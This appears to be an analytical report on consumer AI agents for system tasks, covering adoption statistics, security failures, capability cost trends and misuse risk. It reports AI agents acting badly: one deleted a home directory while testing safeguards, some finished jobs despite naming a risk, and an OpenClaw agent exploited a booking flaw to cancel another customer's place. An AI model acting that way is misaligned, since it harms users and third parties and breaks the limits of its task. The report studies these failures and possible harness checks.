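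Default settings seem to have a strong effect. Most of the exposed OpenClaw panels in January still required a token, even though their owners had opened them to the public internet. But defaults are set for convenience as often as for safety. Popov's administration page was public because of a rule an installer had added automatically, and Ollama is private or open depending on which official installation a person uses.

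A sandbox works only if nothing in it gives access to files outside it. The developer who lost 48,218 files had asked for the work to be done in a separate test copy, but the copy was full of links to the originals. A separate machine with no access to the family's other devices would be much safer, and it requires a purchase more than a skill.

Backups are the best protection for beginners because they work whatever the cause of the damage, as long as the agent can't reach them. An external disk unplugged after copying would have limited the loss in all three cases above. If the agent handles the backups, the user still has to know how to keep them safe. Deng and colleagues found one application whose agent exported the database as a safety copy and left the user to keep it out of the public code. The user published the copy, which contained email addresses and scrambled passwords.

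Self-checking has the weakest record. In the replay experiment, Deng and colleagues changed one thing at a time and counted how often the old flaw came back.

| Condition | Flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short request, GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.7% |
| Same, plus "review your changes" | 23.8% |
| Same, plus a security checklist in the harness | 11.9% |
| Same request, weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Same request, stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |

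Asking the agent to review its work made almost no difference, while giving it a specific list of security steps cut the rate by more than half. In Ma's data-science study, a general request to check the work also left the error in place. The stronger model did no better than the middle one, although models released since then may. If the checklist's effect held for every flaw in the audit, the average application would go from about six flaws to just under three, which is better but still not safe. Deng and colleagues did not test the checklist together with the "ready for production" wording, and the combination might do better.

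An agent's safety test can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Sebastien Guillemot asked for a script to clear up temporary files. The agent tested whether the script would block deletion of his main folder, and it did. Then the test's clean-up step, which reused the same variable name, deleted the folder. Guillemot recovered most of his data because, as a developer, he had version control and session logs, which a family with a folder of photos would not have.

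The main evidence on the other side is Popov's experience, in which the agent found an exposed page that its owner had missed. The replay runs suggest that agents don't reliably act on such knowledge. In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned, the agent's record showed that it had recognised the risk but finished the job anyway, often leaving a warning or a comment in the code.

Deng and colleagues propose having the harness refuse to finish a job while a risk the agent has named is unresolved. This looks worth building, and it would take a decision away from users who can't make it. At best, it would catch the one-fifth of failures in which the agent had noticed something. For the rest, someone or something would have to test the finished system from outside, as Popov did.

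## How many people use agents for this work?

More than a billion people use a chatbot every week, and tens of millions use an agent. The number who use an agent for system tasks is unknown, because the companies that could count them publish only totals for all kinds of work. Each row in the table covers a much smaller group than the row above it.

| Group | Latest figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
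| Use any chatbot | 1.2 billion a week on ChatGPT (December 2026); 65% of US adults in a week (May 2026) | One covers a single company, the other a single country |
| Pay for one | Over 100 million for ChatGPT (December 2026) | Includes accounts that employers pay for |
| Have set up an agent | Over 35 million a week on Codex and ChatGPT Work (September 2026); over 10 million Muse accounts (October 2026) | The two overlap by an unknown amount, and some accounts are idle |
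| Use an agent for system tasks | No count | – |

### Chatbot users and subscribers

At a press briefing on 2 December 2026, OpenAI said that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and more than 100 million pay for it, or about one in 12, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The paying total includes both people who bought their own subscription and employees whose company bought one for them. In February, over 50 million people had their own subscription and over 9 million had one through their company, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The combined total has therefore grown by about 70% in ten months. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November, but did not say how many were businesses.

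Estimates of AI use in the United States vary between surveys. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 51% of US adults did not use chatbots in February, while 24% used them at least daily. Ipsos (2026), polling with the research group Epoch AI, found that 50% of Americans had used an AI service in the past week. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) describes a May poll by Elon University that put weekly use at 65%, up from 52% in early 2025.

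These polls can't all be measuring the same thing. Weekly use is unlikely to have jumped 15 points in two months after taking more than a year to rise 13 points in Elon's own series. The figures for frequent use differ even more. Pew found 24% in February, while Epoch AI's March poll found that only 8% of adults used AI at least six days a week. People who are asked how often they use a chatbot may well report more use than people who have to count days.

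Changes within a single poll are a safer guide than differences between polls. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share in Epoch AI's polling rose from 8% to 19% by August. So Americans who use AI are quickly making it more of a habit, but none of these polls distinguish someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe from someone who has an agent rebuild a server.

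### People who have set up an agent

The best series of usage figures is for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. However, in July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, and began reporting combined figures for the two products.

| 2026 | Users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| February | under 1 million a week | Codex |
| Early June | 5 million a week | Codex |
| Mid-July | 8 million a week | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
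| 21 July | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| Late September | over 35 million a week | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The first three rows come from 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The fourth comes from 鲍's *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*, on the same site, and the last from IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The September total is about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI did not split that total between the two products, so Codex's user count could have grown a lot since June or hardly at all.

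Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that is free to most users, on 8 September. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts. That is roughly 3% of adults in the two countries after six weeks. About a quarter of users engage with it daily, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. They mostly use it for shopping, followed by personal productivity and connecting services such as email and calendars. Nothing Meta has said about Muse suggests that people use it to configure servers.

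OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, could soon add many more. Until 2 December, Dots came only with the more expensive Pro plan and some business plans. That day, according to Engadget, OpenAI began offering them to everyone on the $20 Plus plan at no extra cost and, for the first time, in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It gave no date for free accounts. The change probably made tens of millions of people eligible, but eligibility is a weak guide to use, and Mediasat's account of the briefing doesn't include the number of Dots created.

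### How many of them do system tasks?

OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) says that in June about 20% of Codex's 5 million weekly users, or 1 million people, were "knowledge workers", its term for office workers who are not developers. If they ran and configured software as often as the average Claude Code user, for whom such work made up 21% of sessions in April, a rough estimate is that 200,000 of them did system tasks in a given week in June, compared with the billion people who used ChatGPT that month.

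That estimate could be several times too high or too low. It treats a share of sessions as a share of people, and much of the Claude Code figure must come from professional engineers. OpenAI says that knowledge workers mainly use Codex for reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts, which points to a lower number. But OpenAI's researchers classify a person who mostly runs a home server as a developer, so the million leaves out some of the people we want to count.

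Weekly counts are also a poor measure of this work. If a family used an agent to set up a photo server in March and has not opened the agent since, it is not counted in September, even though its photos are still on the server. Someone who asks an agent for a spreadsheet every Monday is counted every week.

### What OpenAI measured in January

User counts don't measure the overhang, since a person can use a tool every day but only for simple tasks. In its January 2026 report to governments, OpenAI tried to measure how deeply people use ChatGPT by counting reasoning tokens, the chunks of text that a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. Models usually generate more of them for harder questions, so OpenAI treats the count as a sign of how demanding a person's requests are.

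OpenAI compared only Plus subscribers, because they all have the same access to its reasoning models and tools. The subscriber at the 95th percentile of reasoning token use consumed seven times as many of these tokens as the median subscriber. The heavier user also used almost three times as much reasoning per message, so the gap comes both from sending more messages and from making harder requests.

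The same method showed that, among the more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users, subscribers in the leading countries used three times as much reasoning per person as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, rather than the richest countries. Vietnam and Pakistan also repeatedly ranked near the top for agentic tools, which include Codex.

Those rankings don't represent each country's whole population. A $20 monthly subscription costs a much larger share of income in Pakistan than in the Netherlands, so the Pakistanis who buy one are probably those with the most use for it, such as freelance programmers. OpenAI acknowledges this in its note on methods. Several people sharing one subscription to save money would also appear as one very heavy user. Still, the ranking shows that agents had serious users well outside rich countries by the start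 of 2026.

The larger problem is that OpenAI compared users with one another, not with what its systems can do. Suppose the typical subscriber uses 1 unit of reasoning, the heavy subscriber uses 7, and the tools could usefully supply 100. The overhang is 99 for the first and 93 for the second. The sevenfold ratio between them would be the same if the tools could supply 10 units or 10,000. If heavy users cut back to 3 units, the ratio would fall to three and the overhang would seem to have narrowed, even though theirs had grown to 97.

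OpenAI's comparison with its own staff is a little better, because they presumably know what the tools can do. Employees used, on average, 15 times as much reasoning as the median Plus subscriber, but a few extremely heavy users can raise an average a lot. The staff figure also leaves out Codex, the product closest to the work discussed here.

Some of the other evidence should be interpreted differently from how OpenAI interprets it. Among people who use ChatGPT every month through an employer's Enterprise plan, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. heise online rightly objects that the 19% may have jobs that involve no data to analyse, and that OpenAI can't see what people do with other companies' models, so a country that prefers a competitor would appear to lag. The 12% who have never used search are harder to explain by their jobs,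 since almost any office job involves looking things up, although some of them may prefer Google.

OpenAI stands to gain if governments accept this diagnosis, because a government that thinks its citizens use too little AI has a reason to join OpenAI for Countries. The report ends by offering governments education programmes, startup accelerators and partnerships through that programme, and Osborne, who runs it, announced the findings and the programme's expansion in the same post. The sevenfold gap could still be real, but the report gives governments no way to tell whether it is harmful or just an ordinary difference between keen and casual customers.

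### Why do people use so little of it?

OpenAI says people lack "agency", meaning the ability and incentive to put AI to real use. Mollick makes a similar but more persuasive argument in One Useful Thing. He says current models can reliably do weeks of human work when guided properly, but most people don't use their own advantages when working with them. One advantage is broad knowledge, since models rarely suggest an approach the user hasn't thought to ask for. Another is willingness to try things when nobody knows what will work.

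This fits system tasks well, because a person who has never heard of a home server will not ask for one, and nothing in an empty chat window suggests it. Even Mollick, who tests AI models constantly, did not know what GPT-6 Astra could do in Blender, so a person who uses ChatGPT twice a week is unlikely to know what it could do for an old laptop. Near-daily use also doubled between March and August, which suggests that many people's low use was not a settled preference.

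Mollick's examples are weaker evidence of demand. He had one AI turn Zork, a 1977 text adventure, into a 3D game, and another reconstruct the novelist Umberto Eco's library from videos and catalogues. These projects show that the models can do remarkable things for someone with an unusual idea and the knowledge to judge the result, but they don't show whether millions of people have such ideas or would enjoy acting on them. Mollick was also promoting a book about developing these advantages.

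In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans thinks the product is at fault. He argues that if people use ChatGPT a couple of times a week and can't think of anything to do with it on an ordinary day, it hasn't changed their lives. He sees OpenAI's talk of a gap as a way to avoid admitting that it lacks clear product-market fit, the point at which a product meets a need many people have. Willison (2026) reposted the passage that February, a month after OpenAI's report.

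Evans's case is strongest where people already have something that works. Most families keep their photos with Apple or Google, which back them up and show them on every phone without the family having to run a server. A private replacement built by an agent would give them more responsibility and roughly the same result. Much of the gap between what agents can do and what people do with them could exist for this reason, and training would not close that part of the gap or need to.

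His figures support a weaker claim than the one he makes. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has No Moat, No Tech Edge, No Lock-in*, summarising the essay, reports that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. Someone who sent 900 messages averaged about 17 a week, which is more than a couple of visits. Frequency of use is also a poor measure of an agent's value for system tasks. People call an electrician once every few years and still value the electrician highly. A household might need an agent for its network for one evening in 2026 and get more from that evening than from a year of small questions.

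OpenAI partly concedes the point in its product plans. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Simo, the executive in charge of OpenAI's products, wrote that raw intelligence would not be enough and that the company had to turn it into usefulness. OpenAI therefore described the gap to governments mainly as something for countries and citizens to fix, but to its own staff as a list of things to build. The account it gave staff matches Evans's view of the cause and differs only on whether OpenAI can fix it.

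Other people see what an agent could do for them and still don't want to hand the job over. YouGov found that 56% of Americans would not let an AI shop for them and another 24% would insist on approving every transaction, which leaves about one in five who would accept any independent spending. The 10 million accounts that shop with Muse could easily come from that fifth. OpenAI seems to have designed for the cautious group, because a Dot that pays through ChatGPT's wallet needs its owner to confirm each payment.

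National Law Review's *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity* adds that surveys show similar reluctance to let agents read email or move money, and warns companies not to mistake curiosity about Muse for routine use. This reluctance has some basis. Forward Future, an AI newsletter, describes an OpenClaw agent whose owner had asked it to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the reservation system and cancelled another customer's place to move its owner up the waiting list.

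Another obstacle is effort. Forward Future defines an agent's value as the work it saves minus the work of managing it, which includes explaining the job, connecting accounts, granting permissions, monitoring the agent and repairing mistakes. For a five-minute errand, managing the agent often takes more work than it saves. An agent can save more on a photo server, which could take a beginner a whole weekend to set up by hand, but only if they would otherwise have done it. Most families would have left the old computer in the cupboard, so they spend an extra hour supervising the agent and get a server that they then have to look after.

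These explanations apply to different people. In the earlier example, all 100 households already wanted a photo server. Mollick's argument and the evidence on trust apply to the 57 who could have had one but were held back by ignorance, mistrust or delay. Evans's argument applies to the much larger number of households that never wanted a server, and a measure of overhang that counts them as a shortfall will be far too high. OpenAI's definition has this problem because it is based on the typical user, regardless of what that person wants.

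### Does easier installation bring people in?

If setup is a large barrier, use should rise when a company removes it, even if nobody receives any training. Codex is the nearest thing to a test. By June, its use had grown more than sixfold since OpenAI launched a desktop app in February. On 9 July, OpenAI moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work. Combined use reached 8 million within about a week.

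Easier setup probably accounts for part of this growth, but the published numbers don't show how much, because OpenAI changed several other things at the same time. It released GPT-5.6 on the same day, and it reset every user's usage limit when the count reached 8 million, according to 董. A better model and more generous limits would have drawn people in anyway, and some of the new users may have been ChatGPT subscribers trying a new button once.

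OpenClaw is harder to start using, because its owner has to install it and connect it to a paid model. Many people still managed this or found someone who could, since Censys was already finding tens of thousands of exposed control panels by the end of January. These counts understate OpenClaw's adoption, because scans miss copies running safely behind home routers.

A large share of the exposed copies run on servers rented from Chinese companies, which suggests heavy demand in China. People who rent a server don't have to prepare a spare computer. Researchers can't tell from an internet address whether the owner typed the installation command alone, copied it from a video or paid somebody to do it, so the scans don't measure how many would-be users gave up during installation.

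Muse reached a higher count in six weeks than exposed OpenClaw instances did in months, and using Muse only requires creating an account. The comparison is loose, because Meta can advertise to billions of people and OpenClaw can't, and because Muse is a shopping assistant while OpenClaw can control a whole computer. Forward Future expects most people to get agents the way they get Muse, inside products whose users never think about the underlying agent. That would make users even harder to count, since a person whose Dot starts a Codex job might not say they use a coding agent.

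Removing the installation step also removes a safeguard, because people who couldn't get OpenClaw running couldn't leave its control panel open to the internet.

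## How fast do capabilities become cheap and widely available?

A new ability takes between a few months and about two years to get from an AI laboratory to non-experts. The delay has four parts. The developer has to release the model, and the price has to fall to something an ordinary user will pay. A comparable model that anyone can download has to appear, followed later by one small enough for a home computer. Finally, somebody has to build the ability into a product for people who couldn't set it up themselves.

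| Delay | Best estimate in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Until release | None visible for most models; about two months for Anthropic's Mythos class | Nobody outside knows how long a finished model waits before its announcement |
| Until affordable | The cost of a fixed test score halves about every 3¼ months | Comes from exam questions and puzzles |
| Until anyone can download it | 4–7 months, then a year or more to reach a gaming PC | Open models do better on public tests than on private ones |
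| Until an untrained person can use it | About 18 months | Rests on one case |

The delays overlap, so adding them would overstate the wait. OpenAI built its strongest public model into Dots while home computers were still running models roughly a year behind.

### From the laboratory to the public

Developers released most of the 2026 models in Epoch AI's capability data on the day they announced them. The wait is sometimes longer, as with o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which the company announced in December 2024 and released almost four months later. These dates don't include the time a company has a model before announcing it.

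The clearest delay in public access in 2026 was for Anthropic's Mythos class of models. In April the company gave the first one only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at hacking. In June it began selling Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public. The US government then forced Anthropic to withdraw it for almost three weeks. A blogger who writes as solresol worried at the time that people outside the United States would be limited to cut-down models and stay permanently six months to a year behind American companies.

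A company can also permanently withhold a model. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #188* that OpenAI had to pull GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment failures, meaning the model did not behave as its developers intended. OpenAI did release the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, which it pitched as close to Astra's quality at a much lower price, so the public still got most of the ability.

### What a fixed score costs

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured how quickly the price of a given level of performance falls. They used two benchmarks of maths problems, one of PhD-level science questions and two of puzzles, including chess. For each score, they tracked the cost of the cheapest model that could reach it over three years. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

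Their main example is a score of 75% on the science questions, which cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall that was much faster than the average. They name the earlier model as o3, but Epoch AI's own data list January 2025 as the release date of the smaller o3-mini.

A 13-fold fall over twelve months is about 3.7 halvings (2^3.7 ≈ 13), or one about every three and a quarter months.

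None of the five benchmarks involves running a computer, but the same rate can be applied to Terminal-Bench, which does. Vals AI found that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 87.6% of the tasks in version 2.1 at an average cost of $0.50 per task. If costs fall at Epoch's average rate, the same score should cost about $0.25 per task by early January 2027 and $0.04 by the following autumn. The table shows how much the forecast depends on the benchmark used to calculate the rate.

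| Where the rate comes from | Fall in a year | Halving time | A $0.50 task a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Epoch's five benchmarks | 13-fold | 3.2 months | 4 cents |
| Epoch, maths | 16- to 19-fold | 2.8–3.0 months | 3 cents |
| Epoch, puzzles | 7- to 10-fold | 3.7–4.2 months | 5–7 cents |
| Epoch, scores first reached two years ago | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months | 11 cents |
| MATH 500 | 24.5-fold | 2.6 months | 2 cents |
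| AIME 2024 | 3.2-fold | 7.1 months | 15 cents |

The last two rates come from earlier research that *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites. Both tests consist of competition maths problems, but the rates differ by a factor of almost eight. *The Price of Progress* itself estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall per year, somewhat slower than Epoch's average.

Prices on Terminal-Bench have recently fallen faster than any row in the table would predict. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in late April 2026, solved 76.4% of the tasks at $0.74 each. By 1 October, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Flash matched that score at $0.02 per task, a 37-fold fall in just over five months, or a halving about once a month. This is partly because prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score. Roodman and Bye found a drop of 66% a quarter at that stage, and suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge a premium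 for a while. But that rate would only have brought the price down to about $0.11. Xiaomi may also have tuned MiMo to public tests like this one, and choosing a pair of models for their large price gap makes the trend look steep.

### Why the user may not see the saving

The price delay depends on what a job is worth to the person who wants it. Suppose a long repair to a home network costs $32 in model use and the household would pay $2. The price has to halve four times, which takes about 13 months at Epoch's average rate of decline. Setting up a photo server probably takes only a few tasks of the kind that already cost 50 cents each, so the price of the model no longer prevents most families in rich countries from doing it.

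Most people pay a monthly subscription or nothing, rather than paying by the task, so a fall in the company's costs reaches them as a better model or a looser usage limit, if at all. In the same week that OpenAI launched Dots for Pro subscribers, Mowshowitz noted that it had also adjusted its subscription tiers and cut some limits. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes that cheaper capabilities don't guarantee lower prices or wider access. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* adds, citing the full version of Epoch's study, that real users don't keep switching to the cheapest model and so don't get the same savings.

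The blogger solresol estimates that people on free plans wait six to nine months after a leading model's release for a small, cheap model of similar ability, but justifies the figure only by saying "it feels about right". Two examples suggest shorter waits. GPT-5.4 mini roughly matched GPT-5.2 three months after the larger model came out, and Anthropic described its small Haiku 4.5 as equal to the five-month-old Sonnet 4. But solresol, who had used GPT-5.2 to write theorems for a doctoral thesis, doubted that GPT-5.4 mini could do the same.

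Two readers raised good objections in the comments on Roodman and Bye's article. One pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so some of the fall in price may be subsidy. The other said that a benchmark price leaves out retries, checking and the person who signs off the result, and expected the cost of finished, checked work to fall much more slowly. No one seems to have measured that cost, but the objection fits the home server example. An attempt by MiMo costs two cents and fails about a quarter of the time, so the family still has to work out whether theirs failed, which takes as much of their evening as it did in April.

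Better feedback can also lower the price. In firmware tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna, a small model, did as well with the full simulated workbench as Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did with only a compiler, at a thirtieth to a seventieth of the cost. A hobbyist could therefore save money by giving a cheap agent a way to test the device instead of paying for an expensive agent.

### Models that anyone can download

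An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Its developer can't withdraw it or tighten its limits after release, so once open-weight models have an ability, that ability stays available.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The gap grew to six months when the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one, rather than within the margin of error.

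The longer figure is probably closer to the truth. Epoch AI (2026) reports that open models were 8 points behind on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading score has been rising by 14 points a year, so that gap is about seven months of progress. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to public tests. The index also leaves out closed models that companies have not released.

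Later estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows open-weight models trailing the frontier by six to seven months in cybersecurity (October 2026) and by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

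Open-weight models look much further behind on command-line work, though part of the gap comes from the difficulty of the test. When Terminal-Bench released version 3.0 in July, the best closed model solved 34.4% of the tasks, while GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, the only open-weight model on the list, solved 5.1%. On the easier version 2.1, Vals AI reports 85.8% and 67.8% for the same two models. The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 was also wider on the harder test, at 13 points on version 3.0 compared with 5 on version 2.1.

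A sevenfold difference in score is compatible with a lag of about half a year, because closed models were improving so quickly on hard tasks. On version 4.0, the score of Anthropic's Opus models rose from 24% to 65% in four months. A developer that trails by six months during such a stretch will score very poorly on the newest test and well on the one before it, which is roughly what happened. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged in August that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the closed models. Kimi K3 solved 80.9% of version 2.1 in Vals AI's runs, more than GPT-5.5 had managed in April. For setting up an ordinary server, the version 2.1 score matters more than the version 3.0 score.

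### Models on a home computer

Kimi K3 is open, but it is too large to run at home. The largest open models need racks of specialised chips, which solresol prices at $20,000 or more each, so most people who use these models rent access from a company. A model run at home has to be a smaller one, or a large one compressed by storing its parameters less precisely.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models available 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison used mostly general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and Epoch warned that the real-world lag might be longer because small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks.

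Results on command-line tasks support the warning. In the newest relevant result, from Vals AI's runs of autumn 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B solved 58.4% of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Its 27 billion parameters fit on such a card once compressed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 73.9% on the same version with the same harness, so Qwen had not yet caught up with a closed model more than ten months older. Renting Qwen cost an average of $0.68 a task, more than Opus 5.5, partly because Qwen used four times as much text per task.

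Laptops with a lot of memory have gained the most. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, whose memory stayed at 128 GB throughout. Between May 2024 and May 2026, that model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47. Less than three weeks after the release of the later model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, someone had compressed it enough to fit. Compression at that level usually reduces a model's ability somewhat, so the laptop copy may score below 47. A family's old spare computer could not run it.

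Forecasts for home hardware vary a good deal. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, expects one gaming card with 32 GB of memory to match GLM 5.2 in roughly 18 months. Osman's company works on AI that people run themselves, so the date may be optimistic. If GLM 5.2 was about half a year behind the closed models, the total lag would be around two years. Solresol estimates 14 to 28 months for a gaming PC and 26 to 40 for an office PC by adding up a series of intervals, some of them guesses, and admits to a terrible record as a forecaster. The estimate also assumes that each step begins only after the previous one is complete, which the DeepSeek example contradicts.

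### Why the leaders stay ahead

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why wide access can coexist with a persistent lead. They start from the fact that a dollar buys more effective training every year, because chips get cheaper and training methods get better.

Suppose a leading company spends $100 million on training a model while a small one spends $1 million, and that a dollar buys ten times as much training each year. After two years, the small company can train a model as good as the leader's original. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect. But the leader's $100 million also buys 100 times as much training as before, which they call the performance effect, so the small company is still two years behind.

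The leaders' budgets are growing, too. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises about 3.5-fold a year. In the example, a leader who spent more each year would pull further ahead, and the small company would take longer to reach each of the leader's old levels. User prices show a similar pattern. *The Price of Progress* reports that the price of reaching a fixed score keeps falling while running the newest models gets more expensive.

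In the example, followers catch up more slowly than they do in practice. Followers can train on a leader's output, hire its staff and read its papers, and Chinese developers have stayed within about half a year of the leaders with much smaller reported training runs. Also, Pilz, Heim and Brown were writing about the cost of training a model, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't pay.

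This argument matters less for tasks that can only be improved so much. A leading developer can always design a better drug or find a subtler software flaw, but a family photo server has limited room for improvement. Once an open model can set one up reliably, a model two years ahead is worth little extra to that family. For household system tasks, the access effect will eventually be the only one that matters, and much of it has already happened.

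### How long packaging takes

Nobody publishes figures on how long a capability takes to reach a consumer product, but the dates of one case allow an estimate. In June 2025, the best agent on Terminal-Bench could configure a Git server in at least one of five attempts, for a user at a command line. OpenAI launched a desktop app for Codex in February 2026, and in December it added Dots, which can start Codex jobs, to its $20 plan. So it took about 18 months to get from an agent that could sometimes do the work to a mass-market product that let people who had never heard of a command line ask for it.

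Both endpoints of that estimate are questionable. The 2025 agent was unreliable, so the ability had only partly arrived. A product that lets an untrained person ask for a server does not ensure that the server is safe. Novices reached verified success in only 15% of their Claude Code sessions, and they had already found and installed the tool.

Better models can do some of the packaging by themselves. Solresol estimates that when a specialist builds custom tools and prompts around a model, a plain request to a newer model will match the results about nine months later. Part of the evidence comes from AI tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the five best custom-built entrants beat plain models by 5 to 11 points a question. Plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, and at that rate they would catch up in 6 to 12 months. In solresol's own field, machine translation,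 most measures gave a lag of about 7 months and one gave 13.

A plain request in late 2026 does what needed a carefully built harness early in the year, so users need less skill to get good work out of the model. This is much weaker evidence that they need less knowledge of the task itself, such as knowing that a backup can't be trusted until somebody has restored a file from it, because the newer model is still answering the same plain request.

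### Does use spread at the pace of people?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the case for a slow spread. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the adoption and spread of those products through the economy. Invention can happen in months. They argue that adoption and spread depend on people learning new habits and organisations rewriting their procedures, and they expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades.

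Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, because their buildings were still laid out around long shafts driven by one power source. The large gains came almost 40 years after the first power stations opened, once owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors, given workers more freedom and hired differently. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

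A fast fall in price removes only one obstacle to wide use. Price was surely part of the reason electricity spread slowly. Residential power in the United States got cheaper by only about 5% a year between 1892 and 1973, according to Pplware's summary of Epoch's figures, so the price of AI falls further in three months than the price of electricity did in a decade. But the price of DNA sequencing fell by almost half every year between 2001 and 2025, and most people have still never had their genome read, since they have no use for the result without a doctor who knows what to do with it. Hindustan Times makes a similar argument about poorer countries, where the effect of cheap AI will depend on institutions, infrastructure and skills that don't get cheaper at the same rate.

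Both sides can be right because they describe different delays. Epoch's price study and Pilz, Heim and Brown describe how long it takes for an ability to become affordable and for many developers to be able to reproduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the delay in packaging an ability into a finished product, and the years after the product goes on sale when people have not yet adapted their lives or workplaces to use it. Falling prices are therefore not evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, and slow adoption does not show that an ability is scarce.

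The evidence conflicts on whether shorter early delays shorten the later ones. Solresol's nine months suggests they do for the skill of directing a model. Anthropic's records suggest they may not for the rest, since the success gap between software workers and everyone else stayed at five points over seven months of rapid progress.

The argument that AI adoption will be slow is harder to apply to households, because a family has no procedures to rewrite or workforce to retrain. A family can set up its first server in an evening, and near-daily use of AI in the United States more than doubled in five months of 2026. But a family also lacks the support an organisation eventually builds around a new machine, such as a person whose job is to maintain it and check the backups.

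## Does easier access let unskilled people do serious harm?

Easier access to AI has already helped people with modest skills break into badly protected networks on a scale that used to take a team. There is less evidence that it lets complete novices do what only experts could do before. That evidence is growing quickly for computer crime and remains weak for biological weapons.

### The argument from numbers

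Many more people may want to do harm than have the skill to do it. If so, lowering the skill required adds attackers even when the best attackers gain nothing. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* quotes an April 2026 letter in which Liz Kendall, as the UK's technology secretary, wrote that the worst cyber attacks had for years "relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals" and that this was changing.

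Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied the same reasoning to biology in a January 2026 essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes. He thinks unskilled and disturbed individuals might gain the most from AI. In his view, attacks probably wouldn't start as soon as they became widely possible, but there is a serious risk of a major attack as the chances add up across millions of people and a few years.

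Suppose 100,000 people in a country would break into company networks for money if they could, but only 1,000 know how. Each of those 1,000 succeeds ten times a year, for a total of 10,000 break-ins. Then a new tool lets 20,000 of the others succeed once a year each. Break-ins triple to 30,000 a year, even though the tool didn't help the experts.

That result depends on four premises.

1. Many people would do harm but lack the skill.
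2. The lack of skill is what stops them. If 19 in 20 of the newcomers were also afraid of arrest or had no way to collect a ransom, only 1,000 would go ahead, and break-ins would rise by 10% instead of tripling.
3. The tool works for these people against real targets.
4. Defences do not improve enough to cancel the effect. If better defences stopped half of all the break-ins, 15,000 would remain, still more than at the start.

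Total harm also depends on the size of each attack. Twenty thousand small break-ins may do less damage than one expert attack on a hospital group. Biological weapons could pose a large danger even with very few attackers, because a single success might kill a great many people.

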